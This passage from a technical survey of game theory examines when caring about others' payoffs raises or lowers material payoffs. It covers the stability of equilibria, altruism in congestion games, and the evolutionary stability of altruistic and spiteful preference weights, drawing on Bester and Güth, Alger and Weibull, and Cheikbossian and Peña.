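Here u₁₁ is the second derivative of the reward in the agent's own action, and u₁₂ is the cross-derivative. Their sum is negative at a stable equilibrium, so V rises. In the commons game where each agent takes 1/(3 + r) of the resource, the formula gives (1 − r)/(3 + r)³. The gain from raising r therefore shrinks as r grows and reaches zero at r = 1.

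Increasing returns can also make an equilibrium unstable. In one of Milchtaich's examples, a large population contributes to a public good, and each member gives weight 1 − r to its own payoff and r to its marginal effect on the amount produced. Members are willing to contribute some but not all of what they have only if the last unit contributed produces exactly 1/r − 1 units of the good. If a total contribution of y, between 0 and 1, produces 2y + y², the equilibrium contribution is 0.5 at r = 0.25 but only 0.17 at r = 0.3. More altruistic members accept a lower marginal return, and with increasing returns the marginal return is lower when people contribute less. This equilibrium is a tipping point too, since everyone wants to contribute everything if contributions rise slightly above it.

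### Gradual and large changes in the weight

The theorem compares equilibria connected by a continuous path, which Milchtaich calls a local comparison. A global comparison takes any equilibrium at one weight and any equilibrium at another, and stability near each equilibrium is no longer enough to ensure that the group that cares more ends up better off. In the stag hunt with payoffs (3, 4, 1, 0), a selfish group can hunt stag and earn 4 each, while a group with r = 0.4 can hunt hare and earn 1 each. Both equilibria are stable, since an agent that switches alone lowers its own reward. Gradually raising r would not have made the stag hunters switch to hare, so the example does not conflict with the theorem.

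Payoffs rise in a global comparison if the stability inequality holds against every alternative strategy. All symmetric equilibria of two-player games with strict substitutes meet this condition, because the first bracket in the definition is never positive at an equilibrium and substitutes make the second bracket smaller than the first, so the sum is negative. In Game A, payoffs at the symmetric equilibrium never fall as r increases. In Game B, where the actions are complements, payoffs at the mixed equilibrium between the thresholds fall from 7 to 3 as r goes from 0.14 to 0.60.

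For a symmetric Cournot duopoly, a global comparison favours altruism over selfishness whenever total revenue is a concave function of total output. The example above violates this condition because revenue falls towards zero as output grows. However, its high-output equilibrium disappears once r reaches ⅓, so firms at r = 0.4 always do better than selfish firms. Whether firms at r = 0.05 do better than selfish firms depends on which equilibrium each pair is in.

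### Processes that settle

A group's behaviour can settle at a point that is not statically stable, so altruism is not guaranteed to help a group just because its behaviour has settled down. Milchtaich shows that this can happen under the replicator dynamics, in which the share of a population using each action grows in proportion to that action's advantage over the average payoff.

The example resembles rock-paper-scissors. Against actions 1, 2 and 3 respectively, action 1 earns 0, 3 and −2, action 2 earns −2, 0 and 2, and action 3 earns 1, −1 and 0. For any r between −1 and 0.5, the game has one equilibrium, which mixes all three actions. The replicator dynamics converge to it from every starting point where all three actions are present. Yet everyone is worse off at r = 0.4 than at r = 0, with the material payoff at equilibrium falling from 0.069 to 0.038.

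The equilibrium is neither statically stable nor definitely unstable. The sum in the definition of stability is positive if agents shift a little probability from action 3 to action 1, but negative if they shift it from action 2 to action 1. Because all three shares change at once, the population circles the equilibrium and gradually closes in, even though agents would gain by shifting in one direction. Milchtaich's theorem covers only statically stable and definitely unstable equilibria. For equilibria that are neither, payoffs can rise or fall when the group cares more.

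When learning agents converge to an equilibrium, whether a small increase in their shared weight can lower their payoffs there depends largely on how many numbers describe a strategy. Suppose two identical agents each adjust a single number by following the slope of their own reward. Near an equilibrium inside the action range, they converge only if u₁₁ + u₁₂ is not positive. Borderline cases aside, a point where they settle is therefore statically stable, and a small increase in the weight cannot lower their payoffs there. With more numbers to adjust, convergence does not guarantee this. For agents in different roles, each choosing one number, Milchtaich's condition is that the matrix of derivatives of their marginal rewards must be negative definite (roughly, after any small joint move away from the equilibrium, the marginal rewards must on balance favor moving back). Such a matrix guarantees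 convergence at any relative speeds of adjustment, but agents can also converge without one. (The printed theorem for these games swaps "increasing" and "decreasing", as its proof and the accompanying formula show.) An experimenter who sees training converge would therefore still need to compare material payoffs before concluding that the weight had helped.

### Populations of altruists and selfish agents

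Milchtaich's groups share one weight. When only some agents care about others, altruism can lower average payoffs even at a stable equilibrium. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, studied large populations whose members cooperate or defect. Selfish members maximise their own payoff, while altruists choose whichever action would raise the population's average payoff at the margin. If a share z cooperates, with the usual payoffs T, R, P and S, the average is

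W(z) = (R + P − S − T)z² + (S + T − 2P)z + P.

Hill and colleagues proved that altruists can make the population worse off than an entirely selfish one only if W is convex, so that the average changes by a growing amount with each further cooperator. This requires R + P to be at least S + T, and the actions are complements when R + P is strictly greater. If W is strictly concave, altruists who follow its slope move the population towards W's single maximum. Convexity alone is not sufficient. In Game B, W is convex but always increases, so additional cooperators always help.

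The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with (T, R, P, S) = (22, 21, 20, 1). Selfish agents all defect and earn 20. A lone cooperator earns 1 and barely helps anyone, so the average payoff falls as cooperation spreads, reaching its minimum of 16.0 when 47% cooperate. If fewer than 47% are altruists, they defect like everyone else and the average stays at 20. With more altruists, there is also an equilibrium at the minimum, 20% below the selfish outcome. The slope of the average is zero there, so altruists are indifferent between the two actions.

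An equilibrium at the bottom of a valley is fragile, since a few extra cooperators would give every altruist a reason to cooperate. Hill and colleagues left the behaviour of these populations under evolutionary dynamics to later work, but their formulas imply a second harmful equilibrium that is not fragile. Suppose 60% of the population are altruists, who all cooperate, and everyone else defects. Altruists strictly prefer to cooperate, because each extra cooperator now raises the average, and selfish agents strictly prefer to defect. Altruists earn 13.0, selfish agents earn 21.2 and the average is 16.3. Universal defection would give an average of 20, and the average stays below that until altruists make up more than 94% of the population. Altruists still keep cooperating if they consider only how their own choice changes the average.

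Altruism can also make road traffic worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, modelled a network with so many drivers that none noticeably affects traffic alone. Some drivers are entirely altruistic, as self-driving cars might be, and the rest are selfish. For a class of networks built from roads in series and in parallel, with convex delays, the worst-case harm from altruists is greatest when they make up exactly half of the traffic, and it vanishes as their share approaches zero or one. By contrast, *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) cites a result for this kind of traffic in which the worst-case inefficiency shrinks as drivers become more altruistic.

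### Worst cases in congestion games

When there are few enough players for each to affect the others noticeably, the worst equilibrium can be worse if everyone cares equally about each other's outcomes than if everyone is selfish. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. The price of anarchy is the largest ratio, across a class of games, of the total delay at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay. For selfish players and linear delays, this ratio is 5/2.

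Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, extended the result to altruists. In the notation of Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, whose altruism parameter equals r, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4r)/(2 + r),

which rises from 2.5 at r = 0 to 3 at r = 1.

A three-player example from Chen and colleagues reaches this bound. Each player has two home roads, A and B, and can either use both or take a detour over the other two players' A roads and the next player's B road. The delay on an A road is (1 + r) times its number of users, and the delay on a B road equals its number of users. If everyone stays on their home roads, each player's delay is 2 + r. If everyone takes the detour, every A road has two users and every B road has one, so each player's delay is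 2 × 2(1 + r) + 1 = 5 + 4r.

The detours are an equilibrium. Suppose one player returns to its home roads. Its A road then has three users and its B road two, so its delay is 3(1 + r) + 2 = 5 + 3r. Returning saves the player r but adds 1 to the others' total delay. A selfish player would therefore return, but a player who gives the others' delay weight r has no reason to, because the weighted harm is also r.

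The delays in this example change with r, so the rising bound does not show what happens in a single game as its players become more altruistic. Fixing the delay on each A road at 1.5 times its number of users allows that comparison. Selfish players then always do best on their home roads, and their total delay is 7.5, the lowest possible. When r exceeds 0.5, those routes remain an equilibrium, but the detours become one too, with a total delay of 21. This does not contradict Milchtaich's result, because altruism has added a separate equilibrium rather than gradually worsening the original one. The price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium, regardless of how it arose.

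The best equilibrium, by contrast, has a total delay of at most 2/(1 + r) times the minimum, as Chen and colleagues proved. This limit falls from 2 to 1 as r rises from 0 to 1. Altruists are reluctant to make switches that hurt others, which makes good outcomes easier to sustain, but also some bad ones.

The same reluctance has a larger effect when players split the cost of facilities. Suppose n players all use a facility costing n/(1 − r), although another would cost 1 in total. A player who moves to the cheaper facility saves r/(1 − r), but the others must then pay an extra 1/(1 − r) between them. If players give each other's costs weight r, these effects cancel, so nobody moves. The price of anarchy is n/(1 − r), which for ten players is 10 when they are selfish and 20 when r = 0.5.

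Altruism improves the worst case in some congestion games. If every player chooses a single resource from a shared list and delays are linear, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + r), which falls from 1.33 to 1 as the altruism level r rises from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues found that it also falls as the share of complete altruists in an otherwise selfish group grows. These results assume that players do not randomise. If m players each choose at random among m identical resources, their choices form an equilibrium at any level of altruism, and their expected total delay is nearly twice the minimum.

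Learning agents can reach the bad equilibria. Hoefer and Skopalik showed in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that congestion games with linear delays remain potential games when players are altruistic. Players who make improving switches one at a time must therefore eventually stop at an equilibrium, but it could be the one with the detours. Chen and colleagues proved that the bound for linear delays also covers agents that keep adjusting without settling, provided they have no regret, meaning that in the long run no fixed choice would have served them better on average. The average total delay of such agents is at most (5 + 4r)/(2 + r) times the minimum.

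## Which weight on others pays the agent that holds it

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone agent that cares about others does worse than the selfish agents around it, because they defect however much weight it puts on their outcomes. In many other games, a partner that knows this weight behaves differently, and the agent can gain more from that change than it loses by caring about the partner.

Economists study such cases with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari introduced in 1992. Agents in a large population inherit fixed weights, meet in random pairs and play a Nash equilibrium of the game their weights create. Weights whose holders earn above-average material payoffs then become more common. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, describes behaviour as adjusting quickly until it reaches an equilibrium for the existing weights, after which the mix of weights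 shifts slowly.

To test whether a weight r is evolutionarily stable, suppose that everyone in a large population holds it except for a few newcomers with some other weight. Residents and newcomers alike almost always meet residents, so the test compares what a newcomer earns against a resident with what a resident earns against another resident. If every possible newcomer earns less, r is stable. Newcomers that care about others are too rare to benefit from meeting each other.

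### A visible weight changes the partner's action

Bester and Güth applied this test to altruism in 1998, using a game that Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through in detail. If agent 1 plays x and agent 2 plays y, agent 1's material payoff is

P(x, y) = x(ky + m − x).

The actions could be hours of work on a joint project. The positive number m is the return on the first bit of effort when the partner does nothing, and k, between −1 and 1, is the cross-derivative. Efforts are complements when k is positive and substitutes when it is negative.

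An agent with weight r maximises x(ky + m − x) + r y(kx + m − y). This is concave in x, and its slope is zero where ky + m − 2x + rky = 0, so the best response is

x = m/2 + k(1 + r)y/2.

The weight changes only the slope of this line. When k is positive, an agent that cares more responds more strongly to its partner's effort. If the two agents have weights r₁ and r₂, their lines cross where agent 1 plays

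x = m[2 + (1 + r₁)k]/[4 − (1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)k²].

Suppose k = 0.5 and everyone is selfish, and then a newcomer with a weight of ⅓ appears. The table gives efforts in units of m and payoffs in units of m².

| Pair | First agent's effort | Partner's effort | First agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Newcomer with visible weight ⅓, selfish partner | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.446 | 0.465 |
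| Newcomer with hidden weight ⅓, selfish partner | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.441 | 0.463 |

The newcomer works harder than is best for its own payoff. If its partner can't see the weight and keeps working as before, the newcomer earns 0.441, less than the 0.444 that selfish agents earn with each other. If the partner can see the weight, it expects more effort from the newcomer, which makes it worthwhile for the partner to work harder too. The newcomer then earns 0.446 and its weight spreads. Its selfish partner earns even more, 0.465, but selfish agents are rarely paired with newcomers, so they earn 0.444 on average.

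The advantage is small, about 0.4%, so it would disappear if holding the weight or making it visible reduced the agent's payoff by more than that.

### The stable weight

To find the weight that no newcomer can beat, consider a newcomer with weight v among residents with weight r. The newcomer's weight determines how much effort it makes, and a resident partner responds along its own best-response line, whose slope is b = k(1 + r)/2. A small increase in the newcomer's effort x therefore raises the partner's effort y by b times as much. Per unit of extra effort, the newcomer's material payoff changes by

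(m + ky − 2x) + b kx.

The bracket is the direct effect of working harder, and the last term is the benefit of the partner's response. Because the newcomer plays its best response, the bracket equals −vky. A small departure from a stable weight must bring no gain, so the sum must be zero when v = r and x = y, which requires r = b.

The stable weight is thus equal to the slope of the partner's best response. Substituting for b gives r = k(1 + r)/2, and hence

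r = k/(2 − k).

This is ⅓ at k = 0.5, −0.2 at k = −0.5 and zero at k = 0. Along the residents' line, the newcomer's payoff is a concave function of its effort for every k between −1 and 1, so large departures don't pay either. (In the form that splits a fixed total between own and other's payoff, the stable weight is k/2, which explains why both expressions appear in the literature.)

Bester and Güth allowed only weights from 0 to 1, so they found that selfishness is stable when k is negative. Bolle and Possajennikov removed the restriction in 2000 and found that spite is stable instead. Alger illustrates this result with two agents fishing in one lake, where m = 10 and k = −0.5. Each agent's catch reduces what the other can gain from more fishing. Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one agent has a visible weight of −0.2, it chooses 4.21, its selfish partner cuts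 back to 3.95, and the spiteful agent earns 16.07. If its weight were hidden, it would earn 15.96.

Spite spreads here even though it lowers everyone's payoff, from 16 to 15.6 once all agents have a weight of −0.2. With k = 0.5, selection instead raises everyone's payoff from 0.444m² to 0.469m². The weight that benefits its holder and the weight that would benefit the group have the same sign only when the actions are complements.

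Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, survey this literature and extend the result beyond Bester and Güth's game. Under their rule, a stable weight is positive when actions are complements, negative when they are substitutes and zero when the cross-derivative is zero. The rule applies to smooth payoffs if every pair of weights leads to a single equilibrium, that equilibrium changes smoothly with the weights, and each agent's action always affects the other's payoff. It comes from setting the slope of the payoff to zero, which is necessary for stability but does not guarantee it. If the payoff curves upwards at that point, the population may split into several types instead.

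In a large population that forms pairs at random, selection among fixed, visible weights favours caring about the partner when actions are complements and spite when they are substitutes. Selection favours selfishness when the partner does not respond, either because the weight is hidden or because k is zero. These results depend on each of the stated assumptions.

### Hidden, visible and faked weights

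When k = 0.5 and everyone has a weight of ⅓, each agent earns 0.469. If its partners recognise a selfish newcomer, they reduce their effort and it earns only 0.465. If they can't recognise it, they work as hard as before and it earns 0.473. Selfishness can therefore spread in this population only when weights are hidden.

A general argument applies when weights are hidden. A resident can't respond to the weight of the particular agent it meets, so a rare newcomer faces the residents' usual action. If the residents are selfish, that action is already the best response to itself in material terms, so no other preference can do better against it. *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (Ok and Vega-Redondo, 2001) studied populations in which more successful preferences grow faster. It found that selfishness is stable in a large set of environments when preferences are hidden, but can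 be unstable when they are visible. According to an earlier version of the paper, selfishness can then lose out from any starting point if agents interact in large enough groups.

*The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) considers agents who see each other's preferences in only a fixed share of their meetings. In Bester and Güth's game with k = 0.5, the weight at which no small change raises the holder's own payoff is ⅓ when preferences are always visible, about 0.15 when they are visible in half of meetings, and 0.03 when they are visible in a tenth. It reaches zero only when they are never visible. A small weight can help its holder even when preferences are rarely visible, because the loss in hidden meetings grows with the square of the weight, while the benefit from the partner's response in visible meetings grows in direct proportion to it.

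Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, found a similar sensitivity in games with finitely many actions. With hidden preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium (one in which any switch makes the switching agent worse off) is stable. Most of their results still hold if agents occasionally see each other's preferences, except that some strict equilibria with poor payoffs stop being stable at any positive chance of preferences being seen.

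That exception depends on how precisely agents observe each other's preferences. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, an agent sometimes learns its partner's preferences exactly. In *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Pardo (2017) showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often agents receive it. Frequent but vague information about a partner's weight can therefore have less effect than rare but exact information.

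A visible weight must also be hard to fake. In the example with k = 0.5, a selfish newcomer that convinces its selfish partner that it has a weight of ⅓ gets the partner to raise its effort to 0.682. The newcomer can then choose the effort that is best for itself and earn 0.450, more than the 0.446 earned by an agent that really has that weight. Alger and Weibull, who discuss this problem as mimicry, note the argument that blushing or uncontrollable anger reveals people's true preferences, but point out that deception is common in nature. Visible weights may therefore be easier to sustain where agents can inspect each other than where they rely on what others choose to show.

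Gamba showed that altruism can survive even when nobody can see it, if agents do not necessarily know how others behave on average. In a three-step game, player 1 can stop, leaving payoffs of 1 for player 1 and 0 for player 2, or pass. Player 2 can then stop, for payoffs of 0 and 2, or pass. Finally, player 1 can stop, for payoffs of 3 and 1, or pass, for payoffs of 2 and 4. Altruists, who maximise the total payoff, always pass. Selfish agents stop at their first opportunity if they expect others to do the same.

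A selfish player 1 who stops at once never learns how many partners would have passed, so it can remain pessimistic indefinitely. If agents are equally likely to play either role and altruists make up a share q of the population, altruists earn 3q on average and selfish agents earn ½ + q. Altruists therefore earn more once they exceed a quarter of the population. This result depends on selfish agents never experimenting, since one that tried passing often enough could discover that passing earns more than stopping.

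### Which preferences can compete

Bester and Güth let agents differ only in the weight they put on a partner's payoff. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel allowed any distortion, meaning any smooth term that makes an agent's reward differ from its material payoff. In Alger and Weibull's explanation of the result, a selfish agent has already chosen its best action, so a slight distortion barely lowers its material payoff directly. A partner that sees the distortion also changes its own action, which affects the agent's payoff more. Unless that effect is zero, a small distortion in one direction or the other will raise the agent's material payoff. Selfishness that partners can see is therefore unstable against almost any family of distortions in almost all smooth two-player games.

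The objective that replaces selfishness depends on which family of objectives is available. The earlier commons game, with payoff x(1 − x − y), is the case m = 1, k = −1, and its stable weight on the other agent's payoff is −⅓. Agents with that weight each take 0.375 of the resource and earn 0.094, compared with 0.111 for selfish agents. Fershtman and Judd studied a market with the same structure in 1987, but in their model the owners of two firms deliberately choose their managers' objectives and can reward them partly for profit and partly for sales. In equilibrium, both owners reward sales, which makes the managers aggressive without reference to the rival's profit. Each firm produces 0.4 in the same units and earns 0.08, which is less than the spiteful agents earn in the commons game.

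Some families of preferences also include ones whose holders do not respond to what their partners do. Biologists have modelled animals that inherit a rule of the form x = ρ − λy, where x is the animal's own effort and y is its partner's. Alger shows that Bester and Güth's best-response line is a rule of this kind, with ρ fixed at m/2 and only the slope free to evolve. In the biological models, both ρ and λ can evolve, and one stable rule has λ = 0. Animals with this rule always take the action that would be evolutionarily stable without any preferences. A visible newcomer to a population of such animals gains nothing from commitment, because its partners do the same thing whatever it does. Rules with nonzero λ can also be stable.

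Dekel and colleagues proved that if any preference can appear, preferences are visible and the list of actions is finite, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give a higher payoff if both agents used it. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, mutual defection is therefore not stable. A newcomer's preferences could lead it to defect against selfish agents and cooperate with its own kind. It would then get 1 against a selfish agent, the same as selfish agents get against each other, and 2 against another newcomer. Game theorists call this behavior a secret handshake.

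The same reasoning casts doubt on whether spite is stable. In the lake where everyone has a weight of −0.2, each agent earns 15.6, but two agents that limited their effort to 3.33 would earn 16.7 each. Newcomers could fish as much as the residents when paired with a resident and limit their effort when paired with each other. No fixed weight produces that pattern, so the newcomers would need preferences outside the family Bester and Güth consider. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* identifies this restriction on preferences as a main limitation of such models, along with their exclusion of agents that commit to an action whatever they believe about the other player. Spite under substitutes may therefore not survive if more flexible preferences can arise.

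### Small populations and unequal chances of meeting

The stability test ignores that newcomers can meet each other and that they affect the residents' average payoff. This effect can matter in a small population, because a lone spiteful agent never suffers from its own spite, but the other agents sometimes do.

In the lake, an agent with a hidden weight of −0.2 chooses an effort of 4.2, which lowers its own payoff by 0.04 and its partner's by 0.4. If there are N agents and the others don't adjust, each selfish agent meets the spiteful one with probability 1/(N − 1), so its average payoff falls by 0.4/(N − 1). In any population of up to ten, the spiteful agent therefore earns more than the others, even though it would have earned more still by being selfish. A hidden altruist raises its competitors' average payoff, so it earns less than they do.

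Ok and Vega-Redondo showed that this exception fades in large populations. According to Alger and Weibull's summary of this result, when preferences are hidden and payoffs are strictly concave, selfishness can be unstable in a small population but is stable in a large enough one. Experiments with only a handful of competing agents may therefore favour spite because there are so few agents, rather than because their actions are complements or substitutes.

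If agents with the same weight meet more often than they would under random matching, as relatives do, those who care about others receive more of the benefits of caring. Positive weights can then be stable even when actions are strategic substitutes.

### Altruistic rationality

*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates this kind of evolution in games with two actions. A population of 10,000 agents starts out selfish. Each agent maximises (1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff, where a is between 0 and 1. Agents with higher material payoffs have more offspring. Each offspring inherits its parent's a, except for one in a thousand, which receives a random value.

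The model keeps several premises of the earlier work. Agents see each other's weights without error, can't fake their own, and play a Nash equilibrium of the game their weights create. The population is large, and in the main version agents pair up at random. The model excludes spite, since a can't be negative. But it drops the assumption that newcomers are too rare to meet each other, because about ten agents receive new weights each generation.

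In the prisoner's dilemma, the paper fixes T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0 and varies R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation evolves when R is above 4, which is exactly when the actions become complements. As in Game B, cooperating with a cooperator then takes less weight than cooperating with a defector, so there are three types of agent. Agents whose weight is above both thresholds always cooperate, and those below both always defect. Agents in between defect against defectors and cooperate with agents who always cooperate. When two of these conditional cooperators meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible, and in the model they randomise.

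The population cycles between weights rather than settling on one. For example, when R = 4.5, conditional cooperators with a = 0.15 (equivalent to r = 0.18) earn 1 against selfish agents, as much as selfish agents earn with each other, so they lose nothing by entering. When two conditional cooperators meet, each cooperates half the time, and they earn 2.6 on average. Agents that always cooperate earn 4.5 both with each other and with conditional cooperators, so they spread next. Defectors then spread because they earn 5 from each unconditional cooperator, and conditional cooperators recover because defectors cannot exploit them. Salahshour and Couzin found such cycles in the simulations and in equations for an infinite population.

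Caring spreads differently here than in Bester and Güth's game. A selfish agent in the prisoner's dilemma never changes its action in response to a partner's weight, so the first caring agents gain only when they meet agents that do. Below R = 4, where the actions are substitutes, defectors take over. The paper's claim that these agents solve all the strategic problems of two-action games is therefore too strong.

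In the stag hunt, the simulations end with a population that always cooperates. The snowdrift game (also called Chicken) is harder to reconcile with the rule that substitutes favour spite. With T = 5, S = 1, P = 0 and R between 1 and 5, the actions are substitutes, yet the population evolves just enough altruism for everyone to cooperate. At R = 3, this requires a = 0.5, which means each agent cares equally about its own payoff and its partner's.

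This result comes from how the agents choose among equilibria. Two selfish agents have three equilibria in this game, and the model uses the one in which both randomise. In that equilibrium, each agent's probability of cooperating must leave the other indifferent between its two actions. At R = 3, selfish agents cooperate a third of the time and earn 1.67 each. If an agent with a = 0.3 replaces one of them, the newcomer still cooperates a third of the time, but its selfish partner must now cooperate 73% of the time to keep it indifferent, so the newcomer earns 3.27. The newcomer gains from its weight because its partner responds with a large and rather artificial increase in cooperation.

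When Salahshour and Couzin had agents play equilibria without randomising, the snowdrift population evolved so that one agent in each pair cooperated and the other defected, instead of evolving towards universal cooperation as it had before. Alger and Weibull's rule covers neither version, because it requires a single equilibrium for each pair of weights.

Other changes to the model had less effect. Placing agents on a grid, where each plays with its four neighbours, made little difference. In smaller populations, or with fewer mutations, one type could reach fixation by chance, and the population then alternated between long periods of high and low altruism. Salahshour and Couzin left uncertainty about weights to later work, although hidden weights would remove the conditional cooperators' protection in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators could not recognise a defector among them, and it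 would earn 5 instead of R.

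## Where concavity is assumed and where it fails

The stable weight in Bester and Güth's game depends on concavity in two ways. An agent's reward is concave in its own effort when its partner's effort is held fixed, so setting the slope of the reward to zero finds the agent's best response. Setting the slope of a newcomer's material payoff to zero finds the best weight only if that payoff, including the effect of the partner's response to the newcomer's weight, curves downwards around it.

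The first condition does not imply the second. Suppose the partner's effort is B(x) when the newcomer's effort is x. The newcomer then earns P(x, B(x)), and the second derivative of this payoff is

∂²P/∂x² + 2(∂²P/∂x∂y)B′ + (∂²P/∂y²)(B′)² + (∂P/∂y)B″.

Strict concavity of the material payoff in the newcomer's own effort makes only the first term negative. If the partner's effort helps the newcomer and B curves upwards, the last term is positive and can outweigh the rest. When it does, a point of zero slope is a minimum, and newcomers with slightly higher or lower weights earn more than the residents.

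### A public good with adjustable complementarity

Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, found a fairly ordinary game in which this happens. Groups of n agents, drawn at random from a very large population, produce a public good. If the efforts are e₁ to e_n, the amount produced is

G = [(e₁^(1−σ) + … + e_n^(1−σ))/n]^(1/(1−σ)),

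and agent i's material payoff is

P_i = G^α − e_i^β/β.

The parameter σ measures complementarity. At σ = 0, G is the average effort, so one agent's work can fully replace another's, as when people bail out a boat. As σ grows without limit, G approaches the smallest effort, as when each person maintains one section of a dyke. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, gives diminishing returns to the good, and β, at least 1, determines how steeply the cost of effort rises.

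Each agent adds r times the others' payoffs to its own. Its reward is strictly concave in its own effort, and the slope is zero where

e_i^(β+σ−1) = (α/n)[1 + (n − 1)r_i] G^(α+σ−1).

Cheikbossian and Peña proved that, between the extremes of perfect substitutes and perfect complements, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone contributes. Concavity therefore fulfils its first role throughout this range.

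The exponent α + σ − 1 determines how an agent reacts when others contribute more. Diminishing returns make further units less valuable as G grows, with strength 1 − α, while complementarity makes the agent's own effort more productive, with strength σ. Efforts are therefore complements when σ exceeds 1 − α and substitutes when σ is smaller.

For two agents, the weight with zero slope is again equal to the slope of the partner's best response. When both start with the same effort, a 1% rise in one agent's effort raises G by half a per cent directly, and the partner's reaction changes G by half as much again as it changes the partner's effort. Solving for that reaction gives a slope of (α + σ − 1)/[2(β − α) + α + σ − 1]. For groups of any size, Cheikbossian and Peña obtained

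r* = (α + σ − 1)/[n(β − α) + α + σ − 1].

The denominator is always positive, so r* is positive if σ exceeds 1 − α and negative if σ is below it. Group size and the steepness of costs affect the magnitude of r* but not its sign.

### Where a population goes and whether it stays

Biologists call r* a singular point. Cheikbossian and Peña analyzed this point using adaptive dynamics, a method for studying how a population changes through a series of small mutations. Like the earlier test for a stable weight, the method compares a rare newcomer with the residents. Let f(v, r) be the material payoff of a newcomer with weight v minus that of a resident with weight r.

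The selection gradient D(r) is the first derivative of f with respect to v at v = r. If it is positive, newcomers with slightly higher weights do better than residents and replace them. If it is negative, slightly lower weights spread. For example, when α = 0.5, β = 1, n = 2 and σ = 0.1, D(r) has the same sign as −0.4 − 0.6r. The gradient is negative for selfish agents (r = 0), so their weight falls. When r is below −⅔, the gradient is positive and the weight rises.

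The population therefore moves towards −⅔ from either side, which makes this weight convergence stable. In general, a singular point is convergence stable if D decreases through zero there. Cheikbossian and Peña proved that r* always meets this condition in their game.

Whether the population stays at r* depends on the second derivative of f with respect to v. If it is negative at v = r = r*, newcomers with weights slightly above or below r* earn less than residents, and r* is evolutionarily stable against small mutations. If it is positive, these newcomers earn more than residents. Selection then brings the population to r* before splitting it into groups with different weights, a process called evolutionary branching.

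The two tests can disagree because

dD/dr = ∂²f/∂v² + ∂²f/∂v∂r.

The last term measures how a newcomer's gain from having a higher weight changes with the residents' weight. If it is negative enough, D slopes downwards even though f curves upwards in v. *Evolution of quantitative traits* (Lehmann and Mullon, 2025), a general analysis of how lasting variety evolves, calls this negative trait-dependent selection, meaning that selection for more of a trait weakens as the population expresses it more. Lehmann and Mullon identify it as a necessary condition for variety to emerge gradually from a uniform population.

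### Why a different weight can pay in both directions

The equilibrium formula illustrates this for pairs with α = 0.5 and β = 1. In the table, a newcomer meets a resident whose weight is r*. The first row for each σ gives the values when two residents meet.

| σ | Residents' weight r* | First agent's weight | First agent's effort | Partner's effort | First agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
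| 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.1523 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0.0488 | 0.0321 | 0.1517 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | −0.35 | 0.0238 | 0.0384 | 0.1518 |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0764 |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | −0.60 | 0.0158 | 0.0026 | 0.0786 |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | −0.75 | 0.0007 | 0.0121 | 0.0771 |

Both newcomers earn less than residents at σ = 0.3 but more at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.1, the newcomer with a weight of −0.75 almost stops working, and its partner makes up 82% of the lost effort. The newcomer with a weight of −0.60 more than doubles its effort, and its partner cuts back by only 49% of the increase. If the partner's response were linear, it would offset 67% of the change in both cases, and neither newcomer would gain. At σ = 0.3, the partners offset 28% and 22% of the change, so the response curves much less.

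Cheikbossian and Peña explain branching by noting that partners readily compensate for any reduction in an agent's contribution. This explains why a newcomer that works less gains. A newcomer that works more also gains, because its partner's effort is already low and the partner has little left to cut.

Small differences in weight have large effects here because the ratio of two agents' efforts equals the ratio of their values of 1 + (n − 1)r, raised to the power 1/(β + σ − 1). With β = 1, the power is 3.3 at σ = 0.3 and 10 at σ = 0.1. In the limit β = 1 and σ = 0, only the agents with the highest weight contribute.

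### The simulations

Cheikbossian and Peña checked these predictions in simulated populations of 5,000 agents. In each generation, agents form random groups, earn the equilibrium payoffs and leave more offspring if they earn more. Offspring inherit their parent's weight, but in one in a hundred the weight changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.001. Each simulation starts with nearly selfish agents and runs for 20,000 generations. All simulations use α = 0.5 and β = 1, so efforts are complements when σ is above 0.5.

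| σ | Group size | σ below which r* branches | Singular weight r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.186 | 0.17 | one type, caring about others |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.186 | −0.25 | one type, spiteful |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.186 | −0.67 | approaches r*, then splits |
| 0.16 | 2 | 0.186 | −0.52 | approaches r*, then splits |
| 0.16 | 4 | 0.141 | −0.20 | one type, spiteful |

The population at σ = 0.3 shows that having efforts as substitutes is not enough to cause branching. Efforts become substitutes when σ falls below 0.5, but branching in pairs requires σ below about 0.186. Cheikbossian and Peña proved that the branching threshold is always below 1 − α, so a positive r* is always evolutionarily stable, and only spiteful populations branch in this game.

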